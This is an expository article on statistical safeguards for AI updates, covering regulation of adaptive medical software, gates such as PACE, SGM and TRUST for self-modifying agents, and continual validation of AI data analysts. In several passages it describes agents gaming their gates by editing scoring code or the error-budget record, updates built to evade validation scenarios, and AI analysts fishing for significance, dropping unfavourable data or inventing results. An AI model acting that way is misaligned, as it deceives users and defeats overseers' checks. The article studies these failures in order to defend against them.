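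The 2024 edition covers both manual updates and those the software makes automatically. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what may change. It also prefers a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. In one of its examples, the manufacturer of a hospital monitor wants to reduce false alarms. It may retrain the model as long as the new version significantly lowers the false-alarm rate and keeps sensitivity within a stated margin of the original device's.

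Several recommendations help prevent bio-creep. Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original and the last modified version, and describe the cumulative effect of all planned changes. They should not release a change that fails its test because of a problem with the plan itself. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will avoid learning too much about test data they reuse.

The two comparisons can still miss a gradual decline. Suppose a plan allows a loss of 0.5 percentage points in each comparison, and updates raise sensitivity from 90% to 95%. Later updates could lower it by 0.5 points at a time, reaching 89.5% after 11 updates without failing either comparison. Under aACP-BAC, nearly all of these updates would count as bad approvals, because they are also compared with the version that reached 95%.

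Another rule limits bio-creep between products. Many US devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. A modified version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

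### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an independent conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. As in the US, the provider can therefore get approval for a series of updates before making them.

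Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if a program rarely recommends scans for one group of patients, doctors will find fewer illnesses in that group, and the program may then learn that its members rarely need scans. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Under Article 72, they must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

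These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and all its rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That regulation amends the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. The high-risk duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission can now also limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already provides equal protection.

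### No error limit for the whole sequence

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a standard that applies at every moment, because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. But it sets no numerical limit and no probability of error. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each planned change. These usually concern averages over patients, such as sensitivity, though the FDA also wants results for high-risk groups. Neither the guidance nor these articles of the AI Act require a bound on the probability of approving a bad update anywhere in a sequence of updates.

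A manufacturer could follow the FDA's recommendations, test each of 20 updates at the 5% level, and still have a 64% chance that at least one bad update is approved. This figure assumes that all 20 updates are just bad enough to deserve rejection and that the test errors are independent.

The manufacturer could add the missing bound to its plan. A plan covers a limited number of changes, so the error budget only has to cover those. Testing each of the 20 updates at 0.25% keeps the probability of approving any bad update within 5%, and each test needs only about 2.2 times as many patients as a test at 5% with the same power. To prevent bio-creep as well, the tests would have to compare each candidate with every version approved so far. The bound would apply only to that plan, and a new plan would need its own error budget.

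## Self-modifying agents and the acceptance of bad updates

Some AI agents update themselves and can propose a new update after every batch of tasks, whereas a manufacturer of medical software may release a few updates a year. Most of these agents edit the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and program code around the language model, and leave the model's weights unchanged. A gate compares the edited agent with the current version on validation tasks, and whichever version it keeps becomes the starting point for the next proposal.

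### Keeping whatever scores higher

The usual gate is greedy, meaning it accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* describes a failure of this rule in an agent that writes programs. In round 17, the agent proposed a new rule for when to stop checking its code. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the gate accepted the edit, but the agent then did worse on problems it had not been tested on.

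*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often greedy gates make such mistakes. The agents were language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that solved school maths problems and edited their own prompts. When no real improvement was available, the greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those edits did not improve results on fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. ZayxShawn compares such an agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant.

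PACE replaces the greedy rule with a betting test. It runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The evidence starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the candidate is right, and halves whenever only the incumbent is right. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. For the edit in round 17, four gains and two losses would give

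1.5⁴ × 0.5² = 1.3,

which is nowhere near enough. In the experiment without a real improvement, PACE accepted less than one edit per run on average. In another, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction into the prompt, and PACE accepted the edit that removed it and nothing else. It also needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate, because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

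The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If an agent tests 100 useless candidates, PACE allows an average of up to five bad approvals, and it sets no limit for the run as a whole.

### A limit on ever accepting a bad update

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set such a limit. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for complex learning systems, so the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) asks for statistical evidence instead. Wu and colleagues published the method in October 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. They count an approval as bad if the candidate's true mean score is not higher than the incumbent's. The protocol has five steps:

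1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The gate freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The gate opens test number k and permanently records its error level α_k before any results come in.
4. It runs both versions on newly drawn tasks. If the evidence reaches 1/α_k, the candidate replaces the incumbent.
5. The gate records the outcome, and the agent continues from the version now in use. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its error level.

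Let X(i) be the candidate's score on task i minus the incumbent's, which lies between −1 and 1. After n tasks the evidence is

E(n) = (1 + λX(1)) × (1 + λX(2)) × … × (1 + λX(n)),

where the stake λ is at least 0 and below 1. If the candidate is no better, the mean of each X(i) is at most 0, so E(n) is an e-process.

The error levels are

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)],

where δ is the error budget for the whole run. These are the shrinking shares from the first section. They add up to δ because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so all the terms except the first cancel. With δ = 5%, the evidence must reach 40 in the first test, 120 in the second and 2,200 in the tenth.

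To prove the guarantee, let H(k) be the event that candidate k is no better than the incumbent, and A(k) the event that the gate accepts it. The history before test k determines both versions, so it also determines whether H(k) is true, although nobody knows the answer. Whenever H(k) is true, Ville's inequality limits the probability of A(k), given that history, to α_k. Hence P(H(k) and A(k)) ≤ α_k. Adding up these probabilities (the union bound) gives

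P(a bad approval at any k ≥ 1) ≤ α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … = δ.

The tests need not be independent, so the agent can use everything it has learned from earlier tests to design the next candidate. If the tasks in each test are a fair sample given that history, then with a probability of at least 95%, every accepted update is a real improvement. In those runs the mean score never falls, so there is no bio-creep.

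The theorem does not guarantee any progress, and a gate that rejected every candidate would satisfy it.

### What the stricter gate costs

Wu and colleagues first tested SGM on a numerical problem where they could calculate every candidate's true quality. A program approximates the integrals of 36 functions by dividing an interval into 8 to 64 parts, and each update changes the number of parts. A candidate's score is the share of functions it integrates with an error of at most 0.001. They ran each gate 2,000 times for 40 rounds. All the gates first screened candidates on eight randomly drawn functions.

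| Gate | Runs with a bad approval | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test of each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then SGM with 5% for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

SGM prevented every bad approval but needed 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. Testing each candidate separately at 5% worked just as well and needed slightly fewer evaluations. When the permitted error was 0.0001, screening alone made no bad approvals and reached the same final score, so the additional tests brought no benefit.

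In a second set of simulations, separate tests led to a bad approval in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for SGM. Nearly all of the difference came from updates that had no effect, and separate tests accepted a harmful update in at most one run out of 2,000. SGM also rejected more good updates. When most improvements were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 good updates per run, compared with 1.30 for separate tests. By the tenth test, SGM had only a 4.6% chance of accepting a typical small improvement, compared with 28.7% for a test at a constant 5% significance level. With the 512 observations available, a better test at SGM's significance level could raise that 4.6% to at most 14.6%.

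A budget for the whole run may still be useful despite these results, because the runs were short. Only about four candidates with no effect passed screening in each run, so small errors had little chance to add up.

SGM's approvals rest on a valid test in only one run on a real learning system, and that run had two decisions. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, which contains photographs in 100 categories. In each round, the system trained three copies of the classifier further at different learning rates (the size of the training steps) and chose the one that did best on development images. On 25,000 random images, the first candidate correctly classified 3,941 that the incumbent got wrong, while the incumbent correctly classified 954 that the candidate got wrong, so the gate accepted the candidate. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%.

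The second candidate, trained from the first, scored 0.4 points higher on the development images. In the test, only the candidate was right on 401 images and only the incumbent was right on 405, and the gate rejected the candidate. Each test used a fixed number of images and took about half a minute, compared with about four hours for all the training, so testing can add little time when candidates take long to produce. However, two decisions are too few to show how often the gate errs over a long run, and separate tests at the 5% level would have led to the same decisions. Wu and colleagues now call the learning experiments from the 2025 version exploratory, because the records do not show that the accepted updates passed a valid test.

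### A limit on the share of bad updates

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, published in November 2026, proposes a gate called TRUST that limits the false discovery rate instead. As the first section explained, only losses of at least a tolerance ε count as bad. The guarantee is

E[bad approvals / max(1, all approvals)] ≤ q.

In the main experiments, q was 30% and ε was ten percentage points. The tolerance increases the test's power because the evidence can grow even when the candidate is only as good as the incumbent, so small improvements need fewer tasks to pass.

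TRUST sets the error level for each round from the remaining budget B, the number of approvals so far R, and the fraction ρ of the remaining budget that it is willing to spend:

error level = ρ × B × (R + 1), up to a fixed maximum,

cost to the budget = error level/(R + 1).

By default, TRUST divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining rounds, so with a budget of 30% and 30 rounds, each round gets one percentage point. The error level is 1% before the first approval and 5% after the fourth, provided the maximum is at least 5%. It rises with every approval, unlike the error level under SGM, which falls with every test.

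The rule works because a bad update makes up a smaller share of the approvals when more updates were approved before it. If the gate accepts a bad update after R earlier approvals, the run will end with at least R + 1 approvals, so this update makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of them. The probability of accepting a bad candidate is at most the round's error level, so the round adds at most the error level divided by R + 1 to the expected share of bad updates. The rule counts exactly this amount for each round and keeps the total at or below q, so the expected share is also at most q. This bound holds even if the operator stops early because of the results.

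A language model reads each proposal and can raise ρ for a promising candidate or lower it for a doubtful one. It adjusts ρ before the validation results come in, so its mistakes may waste the budget but cannot invalidate the guarantee.

The rule has a loophole because R also counts approvals of edits that bring no benefit. Given enough validation tasks, an agent could collect approvals for trivial edits and then face a weaker test when it proposes a harmful one. Feng and colleagues closed a similar loophole for medical software by counting only versions that tested better than the previous benchmark.

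### When validation tasks are reused

TRUST draws 40 tasks each round from a pool of 200 validation tasks, so after ten rounds it has used about 89% of the pool. The agent learns from earlier results and may propose an edit that suits the tasks it has seen but does not help with new ones. A test that reuses those tasks will then overestimate the edit's benefit.

To correct for this, TRUST requires more from a candidate when a task is likely to be a repeat. It converts each score difference D into Y = (1 + D)/2, so that an average loss of ten points becomes a mean of 0.45. For each task, it multiplies the evidence by

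1 + η(Y − u)/u, with u = 0.45 + ζβ.

Here η is the stake, ζ is the probability that the next task is one TRUST has used before, and β is the strength of the correction, set to 0.01 in the main experiments. A larger u makes the evidence grow more slowly.

The proof assumes that whenever a candidate is truly at least ten points worse, its mean Y on reused tasks is at most 0.45 + β. With β = 0.01, a candidate that scores ten points worse on new tasks must still score at least eight points worse on the old ones. The paper gives no way to determine the right β from data.

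This assumption can fail as early as the second round, when TRUST has used only 40 tasks. One of the permitted edits stores up to three past cases in the agent's memory. Suppose such an edit turns three failures among those 40 tasks into successes but lowers the score by ten points on everything else. On the old tasks, the average change is

(3 × 100 − 37 × 10)/40 = −1.75 points,

so the edit appears less than two points worse instead of at least eight.

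SGM can reuse data without this assumption if the operator accepts a narrower guarantee. Both tests in the ImageNet-100 run drew from the same pool of 49,968 images, but the gate chose the images at random after freezing the candidate. The results therefore fairly represent the candidate's accuracy on that pool, even if the agent has learned a great deal about those images. They do not guarantee an improvement on other images. PACE reuses the same 40 problems in every round, and ZayxShawn relies on experiments, not a theorem, to show that the reuse does little harm.

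### How the gates compared in practice

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* compares the gates on two kinds of question answering and on programming problems, using two language models. Each of the six combinations of task type and model had five runs of 30 rounds. The agents started with deliberate weaknesses, which left plenty of room for improvement. The table shows averages over the six combinations, measured on 300 separate test tasks. Here, an accepted update is inferior if it did not raise the test score, which is a stricter standard than the theorem's.

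| Gate | Final gain, points | Inferior share of accepted updates | Largest drop during a run, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 4.963 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| SGM with a Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| SGM with a Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 0.047 |

TRUST clearly made better decisions than the greedy gate. Its 2.78% share of inferior updates came from only two of the 30 runs, and its theorem alone guarantees only an expected share of at most 30%. The comparison with PACE is closer, since PACE accepted a smaller share of inferior updates but gained 2.4 points less than TRUST.

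The correction for reused tasks also seemed to help. On one combination, the share of inferior updates was 23% without it, 10% with β = 0.01 and zero with β = 0.03. With five runs per setting, these differences could partly be due to chance.

SGM's poor results are weak evidence about whether a familywise limit is too strict, because the comparison changed the test as well as the kind of guarantee. These versions were allowed a 50% chance of a bad approval per run, ten times the budget in Wu and colleagues' own simulations, but they used confidence bounds that are very wide with only 40 tasks. A standard Hoeffding bound, for example, requires a measured improvement of more than 32 points in the first round and 52 points in the thirtieth. SGM's e-process, with a stake of 0.5 and a 5% budget, would accept a candidate in the first test after it solved ten tasks that the incumbent failed, if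 the incumbent solved none that the candidate failed. In the tenth test, the candidate would need 19 such tasks.

### Twenty bad updates or one bad run in twenty

Suppose an agent accepts 200 updates. A false discovery rate of 10% allows about 20 of them to be bad in an average run. With a familywise error rate of 5%, only one run in 20 can include any bad updates.

Neither rate limits the bad approvals in any single run. A false discovery rate of 10% would also permit a 10% chance that all 200 approvals are bad, and a familywise rate of 5% doesn't limit the number of bad approvals in the runs that have any. If every candidate is bad, the two rates are equal, because even one approval makes the bad share 100%. The false discovery rate is more lenient only when good updates are approved alongside bad ones.

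This leniency is reasonable if good updates can make up for bad ones. An agent that answers trivia questions may be much better after 180 improvements and 20 small losses. But if one of the 20 bad updates lets the agent delete customer records, the 180 good ones do not restore them. The familywise limit suits such cases better, although its shrinking error levels make improvements harder to approve over a long run.

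Neither rate accounts for how bad an update is. TRUST counts a loss of 11 points the same as a loss of 60, and SGM counts an edit with no effect the same as a disastrous one. The paper on TRUST also proves a lower bound on the expected final gain in which larger losses count for more, but the bound requires further assumptions and sufficiently large validation samples.

Both gates are also based on a mean score. An update that raises the success rate by two points but makes the agent leak a password once in 10,000 tasks would count as an improvement under both gates unless the score included a large penalty for leaks. Even with that penalty, a test of 1,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of including a leak.

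### Two related gates

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, from July 2026, builds SGM into a larger system called SEA. The language model stays frozen, and each edit to the harness must pass a paired test that uses a shrinking share of a fixed error budget. An edit can also change the tasks and data the agent meets later, so SEA subtracts an allowance for this effect from the estimated gain. The allowance is valid only if the operator knows an upper limit on the effect. The whole system has not been proved safe when the agent's behaviour shapes its future data. SEA raised the number of solved programming tasks from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. The experiments left out the gate on harness edits to save time, so these gains are not evidence for it.

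Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, look separately at the tasks an agent fails and those it already handles well. Their method was first known as Safe Harness. It rests on the inequality

total gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D,

where L is the contribution to the total gain from failed tasks, Z is the agent's failure rate, and D is the average size of the change, in either direction, on tasks it already handled well. For example, if the agent fails on 30% of tasks, L is 10 points and D is 5 points, the total gain is at least 10 − 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 points. The gate accepts a candidate if its estimated L is large enough and its estimated D small enough to guarantee a gain after allowing for errors in the estimates. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to 5%, then with a probability of at least 95% the agent's total improvement is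 at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each approval. This is a familywise guarantee for a fixed number of steps, and unlike SGM's it also says how much the agent has improved.

The rule is cautious because it treats every change on the successful tasks as a possible loss. If the limit on D is five points, the gate cannot approve any improvement to an agent that already succeeds on more than about 95% of tasks. Cai and colleagues remove this restriction with a second rule that measures the actual losses. In an experiment on data-science problems, the gate accepted only two of 288 candidates because its 48 validation tasks provided too little evidence. When the researchers tested the candidates again, 26% to 39% of those from three ways of generating updates appeared to meet the target.

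### Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach

All these guarantees assume that the gate works as specified. Wu and colleagues therefore require that the agent cannot change the evaluator, access to test data, the test code or the record of the error budget.

If the agent could edit the budget record and reset SGM's counter to 1 before every test, SGM would test each candidate at an error level of 2.5%. With 100 useless candidates, each with an independent 2.5% chance of approval, the probability of at least one bad approval would be 92% instead of at most 5%. Deleting the records of failed tests would have the same effect.

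Letting the agent control the evaluator would do even more damage. An agent that could edit the scoring code could give every candidate a score of 1 and every incumbent a score of 0. With a stake of 0.5, the first test would then accept any candidate after ten tasks. A search for edits that raise the score may find one that changes the scoring code, even if the agent does not intend to cheat. After such an edit, the 5% bound no longer applies to later approvals.

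*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes how to enforce this separation. The agent may edit only the harness, and a fixed program rejects edits to anything else. Candidates run in isolated environments, the part of the system that proposes edits has limited network access, and a scan of the test runs looks for reward hacking. The paper also recommends that people review the edited code before using it.

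An evaluator sometimes needs to change, for example because one of its tests is wrong. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows edits to a local evaluator only when its results differ from those of a separate real-world evaluator. Under SGM, a new scoring rule needs its own proof of validity, and its tests must still fit within the total error budget. Approval under the old rule does not show that an update is an improvement under the new one.

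Protecting an evaluator's code does not stop an agent from learning to do well on that evaluator's particular tests. SEA therefore has the agent write its own tests from the description of a programming problem, and uses a test only if the original, faulty code fails it. Where such tests are available, SEA uses them to guide the search for a solution and uses the official tests only to measure the final result.

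## AI data analysts that keep changing

An AI data analyst is an agent that receives a study's data, chooses and runs statistical tests, and makes a decision, such as whether a new drug product is equivalent to an existing one. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, or Type I error. A standard test keeps the chance of this at 5% as long as the method stays the same, but developers keep revising an AI analyst's prompts, tools and underlying model. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent whose estimated false-positive rate rose from 8.2% to 78% when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5.

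Agents also search for positive results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. Depending on the agent, 54% to 98% of the reports contained a significant result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent for product experiments that sometimes recommended removing the days with unfavourable results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, warn that AI makes such selective analysis easier to do and harder to detect.

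Sun and colleagues want every future decision to have at most a 5% chance of being a false positive, no matter how many versions follow. Their method, continual validation, tests each new version on simulated studies before that version makes decisions about real ones.

### Three common checks that fail

A common practice is to test each statistical tool separately. Sun and colleagues simulated two bioequivalence tests that each had a false-positive rate near 5%. An analyst that tried the second test whenever the first found no equivalence had a false-positive rate of up to 5.87%. The increase was small because the two tests usually agree. With ten such tests, an analyst that reports any success has a false-positive rate of 40% if the tests are independent and 50% if no two ever err on the same data.

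Another practice is to test every update at the same confidence level, which lets errors accumulate. If every proposed version is slightly above the limit, the chance of approving at least one of them passes 50% after 14 updates at 95% confidence and after 139 at 99.5%.

Developers also reuse one stored benchmark for every update. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme version of the analyst that has memorised the benchmark. It copies the decision of a trusted reference analysis on every stored study and rejects the null hypothesis on any other. Its benchmark results are identical to those of the reference analysis, but its false-positive rate on new data with continuous measurements is 100%, however large the benchmark is. Reusing studies can also give misleading results without memorisation, as reusing validation tasks can for self-modifying agents.

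### How continual validation works

For each proposed update, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the candidate, including its model, prompts, tools, code and thresholds.
2. Fix a list of scenarios in which the null hypothesis is true. In a drug study, a scenario specifies the true difference between the products, the number of volunteers, the variability of their responses and the dropout rate. If the candidate uses a new kind of information, add scenarios that vary it.
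3. Simulate new data in every scenario, and run the candidate and a fixed reference analysis on them.
4. Compute an exact upper confidence bound on the candidate's false-positive rate in each scenario.
5. Deploy the candidate if every bound is at most 4.52%, and otherwise keep the incumbent. A new version decides only studies whose data arrive after its deployment.

Memorising old studies doesn't help a candidate, because the validator simulates the new ones only after the freeze.

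The rth update has at most a probability

δ_r = 0.004 × 6/(π²r²)

of passing if it is bad. This is about 0.24% for the first update and 0.0024% for the tenth. The shares add up to 0.4%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Another 0.1% covers possible errors in the bounds for the reference analysis, so the error budget for the analyst's whole lifetime is 0.5%. As under SGM, an update that fails still uses up its share.

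As with the comparisons in aACP-BAC, the validator does not have to divide δ_r among the scenarios, because to be approved, a bad candidate must pass even in a scenario where it exceeds the limit.

There are two ways to compute the bound in step 4. One counts the candidate's false positives directly. With 500,000 simulated studies per scenario, a candidate passes the first round if its observed rate is at most about 4.4%. The other uses the identity

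candidate's rate = reference's rate + rate of added false positives − rate of removed ones.

The reference's rate already has a bound, so the validator only has to estimate how often the two analyses disagree. If the reference's rate is 4% and the candidate adds no false positives, this takes 1,414 simulated studies per scenario instead of about 28,000. The validator uses the smaller bound, and δ_r covers both.

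### From a lifetime risk to a bound on each decision

Let α be the 5% target, δ the lifetime risk of 0.5%, and α′ the limit that each version must meet in validation. If no bad version ever passes, a study in which the null hypothesis is true has at most a probability α′ of ending in a false positive. If a bad version does pass, the worst case is that the analyst always errs. Hence

P(false positive) ≤ (1 − δ)α′ + δ.

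Setting the right-hand side equal to α gives

α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ) = 0.045/0.995 = 0.0452,

and indeed 0.995 × 0.0452 + 0.005 = 0.05.

Sun and colleagues call this property lifetime validity. It combines an anytime guarantee about versions with a bound on each decision. The 5% is an average over all possible histories of the analyst, including the 0.5% in which a bad version may be in use and could err on every study. In the other 99.5%, every decision has at most a 4.52% chance of being a false positive, given the past. Because the 5% is an average, lifetime validity is weaker than the per-decision guarantee in the first section, which holds given the past.

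As with any per-decision bound, a long run of studies will still produce some false positives, but their overall rate is unlikely to be much above the limit. Among 10,000 studies with a true null hypothesis, the probability that more than 6.52% end in false positives is at most 0.53%.

### Testing the rule without the language model

One session of the full bioequivalence agent cost about $1.50, so running it on 500,000 studies for a single scenario would cost about $750,000. Sun and colleagues avoid this cost by letting the language model choose only among a fixed set of allowed paths, each of which ends in a decision computed by ordinary code. They validate a rule that rejects the null hypothesis whenever any of these paths would. The agent cannot reject more often than this rule, whichever path the model chooses. A new prompt or a different model therefore needs no new validation if the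 paths stay the same.

This works only if the software confines the model. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some AI analysts wrote confident reports about results they had made up, and the theorem would not cover an agent that could do this. Sun and colleagues ran the full agent on 14 cases, most of them close calls. Its decision matched the rule's every time, but so few cases can't rule out occasional departures.

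For agents that invent their own analyses, Gunsilius and colleagues instead correct each p-value afterwards. They rerun the agent on random subsamples of the data to see whether it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis gives a low p-value. If it chooses the analysis twice as often in those cases as it does overall, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. The correction needs no list of scenarios, but it requires many reruns for each result. It is valid only when the sample is large and the agent's way of choosing stabilizes as the data grow.

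### Two experiments

In the first experiment, the analyst judged bioequivalence studies, in which volunteers take a new product and a reference product in turn. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) recommends ways to analyse such studies. The null hypothesis is usually that the ratio of the two products' average drug exposures is outside the range 80% to 125%, with wider limits for highly variable drugs. Sun and colleagues simulated up to 936 scenarios, many by resampling volunteers from ten real datasets.

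In the second experiment, the analyst decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app after a trial of up to 14 days. The null hypothesis was that the feature did not increase the share of users who bought something. The experiment used up to 64 scenarios, with 20,000 or 100,000 users in each group.

In both experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer. In each round it read a report on the analyst's performance and proposed one update, which either changed a setting or added a new decision rule. Sun and colleagues compared continual validation with four alternatives, using 20 runs of ten rounds for each:

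- No validation deploys every working update.
- A static benchmark tests every update on one stored set of simulated studies.
- An improvement test deploys an update if it has more power than the incumbent.
- Learn then Test checks a fixed menu of settings once, before the first update.

The table shows how many runs ever deployed a version with a false-positive rate above 5%, the highest rate of any deployed version, and the average final power as a share of an oracle's. The oracle worked with the same developer but used very large simulations to accept only valid updates that raised power.

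| Method | Drugs: runs above 5% | Drugs: highest rate | Drugs: power | Launches: runs above 5% | Launches: highest rate | Launches: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 129% | 12 of 20 | 18.3% | 107% |
| Static benchmark | 4 of 20 | 6.0% | 90% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 98% |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 134% | 19 of 20 | 81.7% | 255% |
| Learn then Test | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 52% | 0 of 20 | 4.3% | 80% |
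| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 82% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 96% |

Continual validation kept every version within the 5% limit and lost fairly little power compared with the oracle. Its average final power was 55% in the drug experiment, where the oracle's was 67%, and 20% in the launch experiment, where the oracle's was 21%. Learn then Test was equally safe but could not approve new decision rules, so it missed much of the possible gain. The methods that had more power than the oracle achieved it by exceeding the limit.

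The developer also used rejections to improve its proposals. In one launch run, it proposed checking the results every day, and the validator rejected this with an upper bound of 17%. The developer later wrote a rule that launched the feature early only if the p-value was below 0.0004, and used a threshold of 0.0414 on the last day. The validator accepted this rule with a bound of 4.16%.

In the drug experiment, every version that broke the limit did so in scenarios missing from the stored set, where the drug's variability was close to the 30% at which regulators start to widen the limits. The static benchmark's failures therefore had little to do with memorisation. Continual validation added these scenarios when an update began to use the observed variability. In the launch experiment, the stored set already covered the dangerous cases, and the static benchmark did slightly better than continual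 validation. The experiments therefore support adding scenarios more strongly than they support simulating new data each time. The evidence for a lifetime risk as low as 0.5% comes from the proof, because 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%.

### Beyond the simulated scenarios

The guarantee covers only the scenarios in the validation set. It also assumes that real studies in those scenarios resemble the simulated ones and that the analyst cannot tell real from simulated.

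Sun and colleagues tested the deployed drug analysts in 690 other scenarios, with different datasets, sample sizes and dropout patterns. The false-positive rate stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of them and never exceeded 5.8%. It exceeded 5% only when volunteers with unusually high or low first responses were more likely to drop out, which never happened in the validation scenarios. Even the cautious starting version reached 5.9% on one dataset with such dropout, so the weakness existed before any update. In the launch experiment, the rate was at most 4.4% across all 116 additional scenarios.

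An update designed to evade the scenarios can do much worse. The drug scenarios used 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. Sun and colleagues wrote four updates that copied the incumbent at these sample sizes but used a looser test at some or all others. Continual validation approved all four in each of three runs, and their false-positive rate reached 9.8% at the other sizes.

The validator can fix this by adding random scenarios after the freeze, 113 in the first round and 203 by the tenth. If a random scenario has more than a 5% chance of making a version break the limit, that version has at most a 0.95^113, or 0.3%, chance of passing all 113 in the first round. With random scenarios, the validator rejected all four updates in every run. In 20 further runs with Claude as the developer, the analyst kept 79% of the oracle's power, compared with 82% before. But someone still has to decide what the random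 scenarios can include. These scenarios left out dropout that depended on the volunteers' responses, and the rate still reached 6.5% under such dropout.

For many standard statistical models, mathematics can fill the gaps between scenarios. Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, bound how much an error rate can change when the true parameters move a little. Suppose a test has an error rate of 4.5% in one scenario, and its data are normally distributed with a known variance. If the true mean moves by v standard errors, their inequality limits the new error rate to about

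0.045 × exp(2.49v − v²/2),

which is just under 5% for v = 0.04. The scenarios would therefore have to be very close together. The method also treats the sample size as a fixed part of the design, so it would not stop the four evasive updates.

### A fixed limit or an improvement on the incumbent

Continual validation holds every version to the same absolute limit, while most gates for self-modifying agents only require a candidate to beat the incumbent. Such a relative standard can fail badly if it measures the wrong thing. An analyst that rejects the null hypothesis more readily finds more real effects but also makes more false positives. In the launch experiment, the improvement test measured only power, and one of the versions it accepted launched useless features up to 81.7% of the time. That version checked the results daily and launched the feature if any of three measures, or any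 group of users, looked good.

A relative standard is useful when a measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, has no natural limit to enforce. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that uses one, called REUSE, which can also reuse one benchmark safely. The agent never sees the benchmark or its scores and learns only which candidates passed. The gate then divides its error budget among all possible sequences of decisions. With eight candidates per round and three approvals in the first nine rounds, there are 84 × 8³ = 43,008 such sequences. In 200-round experiments on classifying forest cover, REUSE approved no bad candidates, while up to 20.7% of other methods' approvals were bad. Its final accuracy was about as high as that of the best other method.

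An absolute limit prevents bio-creep beyond that limit, because each candidate is compared with the limit rather than with a weak incumbent. But it allows a version with a false-positive rate of 4% to replace one with a rate of 1%. It also allows power to fall, and a version that refers every study to a human would always pass. A developer can prevent this loss of power by also requiring each candidate to pass an improvement test. The guarantee of continual validation still holds, because the extra test can only reject versions that would otherwise have been deployed.

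## Whether risk can stay bounded while improvement continues

A gate can keep its risk low forever by rejecting every update, so a useful guarantee must also leave room for good ones. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* expresses this as two conditions. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the nth candidate if it is unsafe, and let TPR_n, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. The gate must satisfy

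δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + … < ∞ and TPR_1 + TPR_2 + TPR_3 + … = ∞.

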